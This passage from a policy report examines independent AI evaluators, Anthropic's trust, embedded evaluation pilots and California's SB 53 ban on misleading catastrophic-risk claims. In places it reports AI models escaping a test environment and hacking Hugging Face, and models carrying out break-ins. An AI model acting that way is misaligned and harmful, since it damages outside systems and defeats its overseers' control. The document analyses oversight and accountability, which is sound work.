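- In the second year they paid the more accurate half of auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

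| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Soot and dust readings that auditors put just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust readings that the engineers found just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of soot and dust readings were over the limit, whereas the engineers found that 59% were. The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though some readings still clustered just under the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest firms.

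Plants in the reformed group also polluted less, with average emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower about six months after the last audits. The reduction was mainly in water pollution and in the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group increased the estimated reduction. Capping the most extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14, though Duflo and colleagues had good reason to think those readings were genuine.

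The experiment tested the changes only as a package, because there were too few plants to test each one separately. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began in the second year, which suggests that the incentive helped, but every auditor in the reformed group got it at once. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, for instance, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with rechecks. The experiment is therefore not evidence that an AI scheme would work if it copied only the central pool.

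### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has tried to give people without a financial stake some power over the company. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of stock that lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the board. The stock carries no right to profits, and in its prospectus Anthropic describes the trustees as "financially disinterested". The company gave the trust this power gradually, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

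Anthropic says that existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. Anthropic (2026) announced in July that Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, had joined the trust. The astrophysicist Chris Stubbs joined in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

The trust is further from the decisions than a journal editor or an FDA panel. Its members choose directors, who oversee the executives who decide what to release and what to say about it. Anthropic describes the trustees as disinterested, but not those directors. According to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the trust controlled four of the seven board seats in early October 2026, but one of the four was vacant. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks ties, so he would have decided any vote in which the trust's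 three directors opposed the other three.

It is also unclear how firmly the trust holds its power. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), which carries a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes the trust as opaque but able to stop some company decisions. Its governing agreement was not public in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If he is right, people with large shareholdings can overrule trustees who were chosen because they hold no shares. He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

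Even a strong trust wouldn't settle whether a particular safety claim is true. For that, someone independent has to examine the model.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Testing a finished model shortly before release can miss dangers that arise while the company is training it or using it internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators therefore need to work inside AI companies, with the same access as employees. Apollo stood to gain from this conclusion because it was preparing to become such an evaluator. However, Anthropic's summer incidents, which happened during internal tests, support the conclusion.

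Anthropic gave six METR employees this kind of access in October. They worked in its offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic on 27 November about its redactions of METR's November report. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Legislators now have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. This is an improvement because METR holds no stake in the company, but legislators still can't check the evidence.

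OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised "employee level" access in September. The pilot OpenAI announced in November appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). It involves METR, Apollo, Goodfire and Transluce.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms unusually clearly. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on each request for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may be the ones the public most needs to hear about, since nobody outside can test them. The OpenAI Foundation board committee that oversees safety will get the full report. Transluce will also say publicly which requests OpenAI refused and how that affected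 its conclusions.

Apollo Research's terms are similar. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a term that bars the team from publishing what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team establishes it independently. The team can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, but this rule is hard to enforce because outsiders can't easily tell whether a redaction protects a commercial secret or hides an embarrassing finding.

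Goodfire's role looks more like consulting, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Anthropic is already a shareholder, so Goodfire is in a difficult position as an evaluator, even if the pressures from the two companies partly cancel out.

More than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter calling for stricter separation between AI companies and evaluators. Under its conditions, AI companies would not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings, and the evaluator would have full editorial control. By that standard, OpenAI's ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious limit.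 According to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. A short delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but a long one could keep damaging findings from the public until after a product launch.

### Governments, industry funds and accredited auditors

Government institutes depend less on AI companies for money. Taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which test some models before release. But companies have generally given them access voluntarily, and a government can have interests of its own. In February 2025, on the day it renamed its institute, the British government signed an agreement with Anthropic to explore using Claude in public services.

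The closest thing in AI to the Health Effects Institute's pool is the AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced in 2023 through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The companies and several donors, including Jaan Tallinn, initially provided more than $10 million for outside research. A separate nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund until the institute closed in 2025, and the Forum then took over. No single company controls the money, but the companies collectively run the Forum. Unlike the Health Effects Institute, the fund does not get half its money from a government.

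Another proposal is to accredit private auditors. California's SB 813, a 2025 bill that did not become law that year, would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models. Developers could have chosen which body to approach, and a certificate would have given them some protection in lawsuits. Like Anthropic's draft federal bill, this arrangement resembles the one in Gujarat before the experiment, where certified auditors competed to please the plants that hired them.

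| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Who controls access | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | A central pool | Researchers, at random | The law requires an audit | Auditors report to the regulator |
| Health Effects Institute's reanalysis | The EPA and vehicle makers | The institute | Harvard, which agreed to share its data | The institute |
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors | Anthropic and METR agree | Anthropic | METR, subject to redactions |
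| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce, with OpenAI covering computing costs | OpenAI, which also approves the staff | OpenAI | Transluce, except on internal-only models |
| Government institutes | Taxpayers | The government | Mostly the companies | The institutes, within agreed limits |
| AI Safety Fund | AI companies and donors | The fund, which the Forum manages | The companies, for unreleased models | Mostly the researchers it funds |
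| Accredited auditors | Probably the company | The company, from an approved list | The company, unless the law requires access | Depends on the law |

Anthropic's trust doesn't fit in the table, because it selects directors and does not evaluate models.

### What AI can't copy from Gujarat

The engineers in Gujarat could return to the same chimney, usually within a couple of weeks, and measure the same pollutants. In AI, the company decides whether anyone may repeat an evaluator's work. A law could require access, as Gujarat's rules in effect did, by barring companies from releasing a model until a review is complete.

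Confidentiality makes rechecking harder but not impossible. Harvard could not publish its participants' records, so it let Krewski's team examine them privately. Anthropic could likewise let a second team from outside the industry examine the evidence it redacted from METR's report and see whether they reach the same conclusions as METR. That would address much of the committee's concern without giving secrets to competitors. METR has said that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations, which makes a second opinion more valuable.

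The rechecks would also have to be more frequent. If there is a 20% chance of a recheck for each false report, an auditor who files ten has an 89% chance of facing at least one:

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%$$

An AI evaluator may complete only three major reviews in a year. At the same rate, even if all three were misleading, the chance that at least one would be rechecked is about 49%. With so few reviews, it would make sense to recheck every one.

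A recheck in AI also can't settle a disagreement as cleanly, because evaluators have no agreed unit for how misaligned a model is. The legal limit for soot and dust was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and two teams with the same equipment should get similar readings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer, which would give a second team something definite to test. Paying evaluators for accuracy would be much riskier, because if they earned more by agreeing with the second team, they might learn to predict its opinion.

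The shortage of independent experts may be the hardest problem. The Gujarat experiment drew on 42 audit firms in its first year, and more firms wanted the work than it could use. Only a handful of groups can investigate the most advanced AI models, and one of them, METR, is working with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Assigning evaluators at random would achieve little if they all had friends at the same companies or hoped to work there.

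More funding can increase the supply of evaluators, though slowly. METR announced in August that it had secured about $71 million in funding commitments over six months. A compulsory levy on AI companies could support several more groups without letting any company choose among them. It could also pay specialists from fields such as computer security and accident investigation to learn how AI models work. These specialists would start with fewer ties to AI companies.

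## California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk

Since January 2026, a state law called SB 53 has allowed California to penalise companies for misleading safety claims. Outside evaluators can contradict such claims, but they can't penalise a company for making them.

### What the law forbids

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their own models or about how they manage that risk. The ban could cover an interview, a blog post or a letter to Congress, because it isn't limited to formal documents.

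AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, and they may not mislead anyone about whether they are doing so.

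Catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

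The law exempts statements that were both "made in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances". A company therefore could not defend an unreasonable claim just by showing that the shareholding executive who made it sincerely believed it.

The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue. Late amendments added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly. When Anthropic went public, it was worth $1.5 trillion, more than a million times the maximum penalty for one violation. The penalty section mentions only large developers, so smaller ones are subject to the ban but face no fine under this law.

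### Three claims under the law

| Claim | Does the law cover the speaker? | Is it about catastrophic risk? | Could it be false when made? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer says the catastrophic risk from its model is low | Yes | Yes | Yes, if its own evidence pointed the other way |
| A developer says interpretability will detect most model problems by 2027 | Yes | Only indirectly | Hardly, unless the company didn't mean it |
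| A venture fund says researchers have solved AI's opacity | No | Only indirectly | Yes, and it was |

The first claim is the kind the law was written for, but a violation would be difficult to prove. "Low" is a judgment, and the attorney general would have to show that it was materially false or misleading. METR's doubts about Anthropic's February risk report would not be enough, since METR eventually accepted the conclusion. The case would be much stronger if a company called the risk low without mentioning a serious danger its own tests had found.

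A target date is harder to challenge, because a forecast that turns out wrong may have been reasonable when the company made it. A company would be more exposed if it kept announcing a date that its own researchers had abandoned, or if it said that its tools could already detect most problems. A company could also make a promise legally binding by including it in its framework. If a framework in 2026 had contained a pledge like OpenAI's of 20% of its computing power, the state could have sought a penalty for breaking that pledge.

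Andreessen Horowitz's claim about opacity is the most clearly false of the three, but the law doesn't cover it because the firm invests in AI companies and doesn't train frontier models. Evaluators, campaigners and academics are exempt for the same reason. The law would probably cover an employee's personal post only if a court treated it as the company's own statement.

Anthropic's reported statement to Congress that its models' break-ins were not "evidence of misaligned goals" is a borderline case under the ban. The law covered Anthropic and the statement concerned cyberattacks, but the attacks fell far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe. The attorney general would have to argue that the statement misled Congress about a larger risk, and Anthropic could reply that the statement was literally true.

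### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent allegation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and treated it as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its own framework. OpenAI wrote in the system card that this meant "activating the associated safeguards", though it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

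The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had not applied the safeguards its framework required against a model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI was confident it had complied. The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently over long periods. OpenAI's tests and internal experts had found that this model could not do so, but the company admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this ability.

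*AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's account for The Midas Project, adds that page 29 of the system card acknowledged that the safeguards might not appear to meet the framework's standard. This weakens the charge that OpenAI made a misleading statement, because it disclosed the problem in the same document, though a reader who stopped at the introduction would have missed it. The charge that OpenAI broke its own framework is stronger, because SB 53 treats that as a separate violation and the good-faith exception applies only to statements. Nathan Calvin, who works for the advocacy group Encode, also thought the wording was clear. The Midas Project and Encode both have an interest in showing that the law has been broken, but anyone can compare the framework with the system card.

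Gallagher also describes a possible violation by Google that would be easier to check. When Google updated its Deep Think system that month, a spokesperson said it ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing risk evaluations applied. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggested to the Midas Project that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. If so, Google's statement was factually false. But Google also said it had done further safety evaluations, and the state would have to show that the error was material to catastrophic risk.

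### The attorney general's investigation

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, would not confirm or deny an investigation into GPT-5.3-Codex. He did open an investigation after OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face. He served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In an interview in September, he said his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

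Bonta's statement about the subpoena concerns whether developers "perpetrate or enable cyberattacks", not whether they misled anyone, but the documents he obtains could show what OpenAI knew when it made its public claims. In July, Calvin and the Midas Project's founder told Fortune (2026) that the escaped models seemed to have reached "Critical", the highest danger level in OpenAI's framework. Internal test results would help determine whether they did.

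Employees could also provide evidence, but SB 53 protects safety staff from retaliation only if they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, a list that does not include outside evaluators. In *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, Duball relays a report that OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of them had been OpenAI's contact with METR and Redwood Research for the review of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said the employees had mishandled sensitive information.

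As of early December 2026, Bonta does not appear to have sued anyone under the false-statement clause, so no court has said how it applies to opinions, forecasts or executives' interviews.

### Other states and federal proposals

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also prohibits false or misleading statements by frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature had originally set these maximums at $10 million and $30 million. The higher fine for repeat violations makes it a little harder to treat penalties as a routine cost, though $3 million is still trivial for the largest companies. Illinois enacted a law based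 on the California and New York laws in mid-2026, according to KPMG.

Federal law could override all three. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and KPMG warns of possible challenges under a presidential executive order. According to Gallagher, the White House recommended in March 2026 that Congress preempt state AI laws without requiring companies to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic's draft bill would have kept some federal safety rules, but Mowshowitz thought it would override so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing nothing. Congress does not appear to have passed either proposal.

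In September the White House and leading AI companies instead agreed on a nonbinding framework that includes independent audits. Nobody can sue a company for breaking a nonbinding promise to manage catastrophic risk, but under California's law Bonta could sue a large developer for falsely saying that it was keeping the promise.

### Securities cases over exaggerated AI claims

The SEC, the US securities regulator, has more experience with false claims about AI. In March 2024 the investment adviser Delphia agreed to pay $225,000 for saying that it used clients' data in its AI's investment predictions when it had not built that ability. Another adviser, Global Predictions, agreed to pay $175,000 for falsely calling itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor".

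In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto, a restaurant technology company, had misled investors by saying that its drive-through system eliminated the need for people to take orders. People still had to help with the vast majority of them. Three months later the SEC accused the founder of Nate, a shopping app, of raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases that contract workers were making by hand.

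These cases concern what a product did at the time, which investigators could establish from its records, and none depends on a prediction about what AI would do in three years. A false claim that a company had run a safety test would fit this pattern, but a prediction that alignment will be solved by 2027 would not.

Unlike SB 53, the rule for investment advisers bars them from advertising a material fact unless they reasonably believe they could substantiate it if the SEC asked. The SEC can also act without proving that an adviser meant to deceive anyone. A similar duty would usefully require AI developers to have the evidence before they made a claim, whereas under SB 53 the attorney general has to find the evidence afterwards.

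Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, investors can sue over deliberate or reckless falsehoods that affect the share price, and the damages could far exceed California's maximum fine. But securities law protects people who buy and sell shares, so a member of the public endangered by a false safety claim would get nothing from an investors' lawsuit.

### What drug advertisers have to prove

Drug companies face much stricter rules. Since 1962 the FDA has regulated advertisements for prescription drugs. Claims that a drug works must rest on substantial evidence, which usually means well-controlled trials. Advertisements must also present risks in fair balance with benefits, so one that omits an important risk can break the rules even if everything in it is true. Companies may not promote an experimental drug as safe or effective for the use they are still testing, although they can discuss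 their research with other scientists.

Under similar rules, OpenAI could call Astra its "most aligned model yet" only if adequate tests supported the comparison. It would also have to state prominently that Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. Anthropic could report its interpretability experiments to other researchers, but could not sell Claude by citing a detection method that had not yet passed a proper trial.

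These rules would be hard to copy exactly. The FDA reviews a drug's trials and approves its label before most advertising begins, so it can compare advertisements with the label, whereas AI models have no approved label. The US Constitution also gives opinions on public policy much stronger protection than it gives product advertising. A rule for advertisements might apply to a sales page for Claude, but it would be unlikely to apply to Amodei's essays or Andreessen's statement to the Senate.

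### Would companies say less?

A company that might be fined for a misleading statement about risk can protect itself by saying nothing. Whether the public loses from this depends on which statements disappear. In the earlier example, a shareholder would call a problem nearly solved 90% of the time if it were and 70% of the time if it weren't, so hearing the claim raised a listener's belief in it from 30% to 36%. If fear of a fine cut the 70% to 50%, the claim would raise belief to 44%. But if it also cut the 90% to 60%, belief would rise only to 34%. Liability makes a claim more informative only if it deters false statements proportionally more than true ones.

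SB 53 makes it harder for large developers to stay silent about risk by making some reports compulsory. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule. It can be fined for omitting any of these.

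However, companies write the summaries and can redact trade secrets, though they must explain the redactions and keep the unredacted versions for five years. The public can't request the summaries about internal models. Smaller frontier developers have to publish only basic facts about a model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses, and don't have to publish anything about its risks.

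The incident rules have a larger gap. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but most of the definition requires injury or catastrophic harm. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state concluded the Hugging Face hack did not qualify. OpenAI disclosed it anyway, and in August asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The request helped OpenAI look responsible after an embarrassing failure, but it also sensibly addressed the gap.

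Some evidence suggests that liability makes companies promise less. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher calls it much thinner than the company's voluntary safety policy, with risk levels but no binding safeguards tied to them. Amodei has defended it as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic could therefore keep detailed promises in the voluntary policy, which the law may not enforce, and make vaguer ones in the framework, which the law does enforce.

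There is less evidence that companies have stopped talking about danger. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed security incidents that SB 53 did not require them to report, and Anthropic later called its own models misaligned. Nobody knows what they would have said without the law, but a maximum fine of $1 million probably does little to deter either candour or exaggeration. If legislators raised the penalty, they would have more reason to require fuller reports, so that companies could not avoid the penalty by saying less.

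Someone also needs to check compulsory reports. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with 12 co-authors, argues that California needs stronger outside assessment and better reporting of serious incidents. It discloses that one author has since joined Anthropic and one adviser has joined OpenAI. California took a step towards this in September 2026 by enacting AB 1405 and SB 813, which create a state-recognised system for auditing AI, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). An audit could give the attorney general evidence that a company's claim was false, if the auditor was free to report it.
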